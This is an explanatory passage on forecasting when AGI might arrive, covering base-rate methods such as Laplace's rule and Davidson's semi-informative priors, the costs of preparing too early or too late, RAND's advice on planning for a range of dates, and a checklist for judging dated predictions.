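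Judging by past forecasts, a spread of 0.4 seems too narrow for major milestones. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted. With a spread of 0.4, an overrun that large has about a one-in-4,000 chance. AI researchers also expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but it took less than two. These are extreme cases, so a typical forecast may need a spread below 1.0. Forecasts of next year's test scores have often been close, and a bad record on AGI doesn't justify widening them as much.

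Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, calls the inference from "nobody knows" to "there is nothing to worry about" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. His Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for committing it. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that society should go ahead. Alexander replies that nobody could predict what an approaching alien starship would do either, and few people would find that reassuring. Cowen is right to distrust long chains of argument about the distant future, but that distrust should apply equally to confident reassurance and confident alarm.

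Alexander also suggests giving a 50% chance to any statement we are totally uncertain about, but this doesn't work for dates. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give a 50% chance to AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance to AGI by 2040, which leaves no chance of it arriving in the 2030s.

People also treat warnings that have not come true as failed forecasts. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) compares this to a patient taking an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be dangerous, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient concludes the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

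The doctor said only that each dose might be harmful, so a safe outcome doesn't prove the doctor wrong. That defence doesn't apply to people who said something would happen by a certain date, as Elon Musk did when he said AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. Repeated warnings can also be shown to be wrong if they include probabilities. If an event really has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 35% chance of going ten years without it, but only a 4% chance of going thirty. After thirty years without the event, the 10% estimate was probably too high.

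### Base rates and the starting year

Another cautious approach is to ignore the details of AI and ask how often similar things have happened. For something that has never happened, forecasters sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years without success, the estimated chance of success next year is therefore 1 ÷ (n + 2).

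The chance of failing for m more years is (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) and so on. Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves:

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, researchers have gone 70 years without building AGI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 10/81, or about 12%, chance of AGI in the next ten years. But one could also start counting in 2012, when deep learning took off, arguing that earlier methods had little chance. That leaves 14 years without AGI and gives 10/25, or 40%, more than three times the first estimate.

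Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a worse problem. In 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the rule leaves out even the common-sense knowledge that people rarely build a transformative technology in their first year of trying. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time. Counting in two-year steps lowers it to 83%, and counting in months raises it to 99%.

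Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1 ÷ (N + n), and the chance within m years is m ÷ (N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. These are the results for the ten years after 2026:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
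|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

When the first-year chance is low, the starting year hardly matters, but the answer depends almost entirely on that chance. Davidson preferred 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, partly because 11 ambitious goals in science and engineering had taken a median of 75 years. Davidson calls all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

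By this method, 70 years of failure to build AGI should change anyone's estimate only slightly. If the annual chance of success was 1 in 300 at the start, it is 1 in 370 now. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI by 2036 much less than a 5% chance must have thought, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

It may also be a mistake to count attempts at AGI in years. If every 1% increase in computing power counts as another attempt, a decade of rapid growth in computing power contains many attempts. Davidson's central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research effort and 15% when counting computing power. The combined estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

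These figures exclude, by design, how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, so a forecaster should use them as a starting point and add other evidence. Suppose someone starts at 8% and thinks that AI's progress since 2021 was five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The odds go from 8:92 to 40:92, or about 30%. The factor of five is only illustrative, and people who disagree about AGI would disagree about that number too. But leaving this step out can produce bad forecasts, as it did for forecasters who relied on how rarely mathematicians had solved Millennium problems.

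### The costs of preparing too early and too late

People planning for AI need to weigh how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a government can open a laboratory for testing AI systems now or in two years. Opening it now costs an extra $10 million, because some of the equipment will be out of date before anyone needs it. If AGI arrives within two years and there is no laboratory, the damage is $200 million. Opening now is worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving within two years is above 10/200, or 5%.

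A forecaster with a median of six years and a spread of 0.4 would wait, since the chance is only 0.3%. With a spread of 1.0 instead, the chance is 14% and the government should open the laboratory now. Keeping that spread but raising the median to 12 years lowers the chance to about 4%, which makes waiting slightly better. If the laboratory prevented only half of the damage, the threshold for opening it now would double from 5% to 10%.

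In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues give the case for and against preparing early. If AI arrives before anyone is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If the country prepares and AI arrives late, the skilled staff and good tests are still useful. But money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and hold back open-source and defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened.

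Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can use the difference in costs to justify almost any precaution. If the imagined damage in the example were $1 trillion, a chance of one in 100,000 would justify the $10 million. The decision would then depend on a probability that nobody can estimate.

### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for a range of dates, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. Technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems are worth investing in whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other choices depend on the date. Introducing strict safety rules soon means assuming that advanced AI is close, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs means assuming that it isn't. Planners should state such assumptions and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

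The RAND report gives two examples of such evidence: AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean that plans based on late dates need revision. The software projects are easier to check, because there is no agreed way to measure the share of research that AI has automated and the companies hold most of the data.

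Different policies also need different signals. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it, so security measures should begin when the ability first appears. Help for workers can begin once jobs are lost, but governments need years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so they have to start preparing before then. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.

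The report advises against making the response automatic. AI has passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult tests without a dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what those results meant. A planned review is more flexible, but officials can postpone it or ignore its findings. Naming who must decide and by when would make that harder.

Other RAND work takes a similar approach. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and call for a European preparedness plan. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open. Their strategy does not aim to win the race to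 advanced AI or to slow it down.

The date still matters when planning for a range. A government that needs three years to build a testing programme would be ready for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027, although Sarma and colleagues think the difference between those dates has little practical consequence. They accept that many of their recommended preparations won't be finished in time if the earliest credible dates are right, so they suggest starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

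### Objections to planning for a range

One objection is that wide ranges excuse inaction. An official who hears that AGI could arrive between 2028 and 2060 may pick whichever end is more convenient, or wait for experts to agree, which may not happen until AGI has arrived. Giving a probability for the period the decision covers helps. A 14% chance of AGI within two years is hard to dismiss, given that people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

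Acting as if the earliest date were certain has drawbacks too, as it would have had for medical students who took Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiology. People can make a reasonable case for slowing AI development from a modest probability that AI will automate its own research in 2027. If they present 2027 as certain and it doesn't happen that year, the public may ignore their next warning.

Long projects can also be worthwhile when the date is uncertain. Suppose a training programme takes five years and AGI would make it worthless. If the time until AGI has a median of six years and a spread of 1.0, there is a 43% chance that AGI arrives before the programme ends, so the programme keeps 57% of its value on average. If the programme would otherwise be worth twice as much as the best quick alternative, it is still the better choice.

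### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. The best precedent is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the progress of computer chips. Sarma and colleagues write that the chip industry made it the baseline for its planning. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

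Early dates for AGI may work in a similar way by attracting money and staff, while late dates may discourage investment. This effect is limited because money buys computing power more reliably than it buys ideas.

Publishing a forecast can also make the predicted event less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a 40% chance without new regulation and a 10% chance with it, and puts the chance of regulation at 50%. The overall forecast is 25%. If governments believe the forecast and their alarm raises the chance of regulation to 80%, the chance of AGI by 2032 falls to 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, and the published forecast is out of date.

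Publishing the 40% and the 10% separately avoids most of this problem. A government can also use the two figures to estimate how much difference regulation would make, which it can't do with the single figure of 25%. Lifland and colleagues partly did this when they predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. But a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can blame a slowdown that hardly happened, so the forecast also needs criteria for deciding whether the condition was met.

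Forecasters also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters share social circles and incentives with AI laboratories, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

### A checklist for dated claims

Lee (2026) notes in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that the State of AI Report judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest. The editors rated their previous ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But this method can't be used to grade "AGI 2027", which contains no conditions to check.

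These questions apply to any claim that AI will do something by a certain date:

1. What exactly has to happen, and who will decide whether it has?
2. How likely does the forecaster think it is by that date? A median, an early possibility and a firm deadline are very different claims.
3. Does the date refer to what AI will be able to do, to how widely people will use it, or to its effect on society?
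4. What evidence supports the date, and which assumption would move it by several years if it were wrong?
5. What does the forecaster assume about investment, regulation and deliberate slowdowns?
6. How accurate were the forecaster's earlier predictions on similar questions? Lifland and Kokotajlo published grades for theirs, which few forecasters do.
7. What does the forecaster gain if people believe the date?
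8. Which decisions would change if the event came five years earlier or later?
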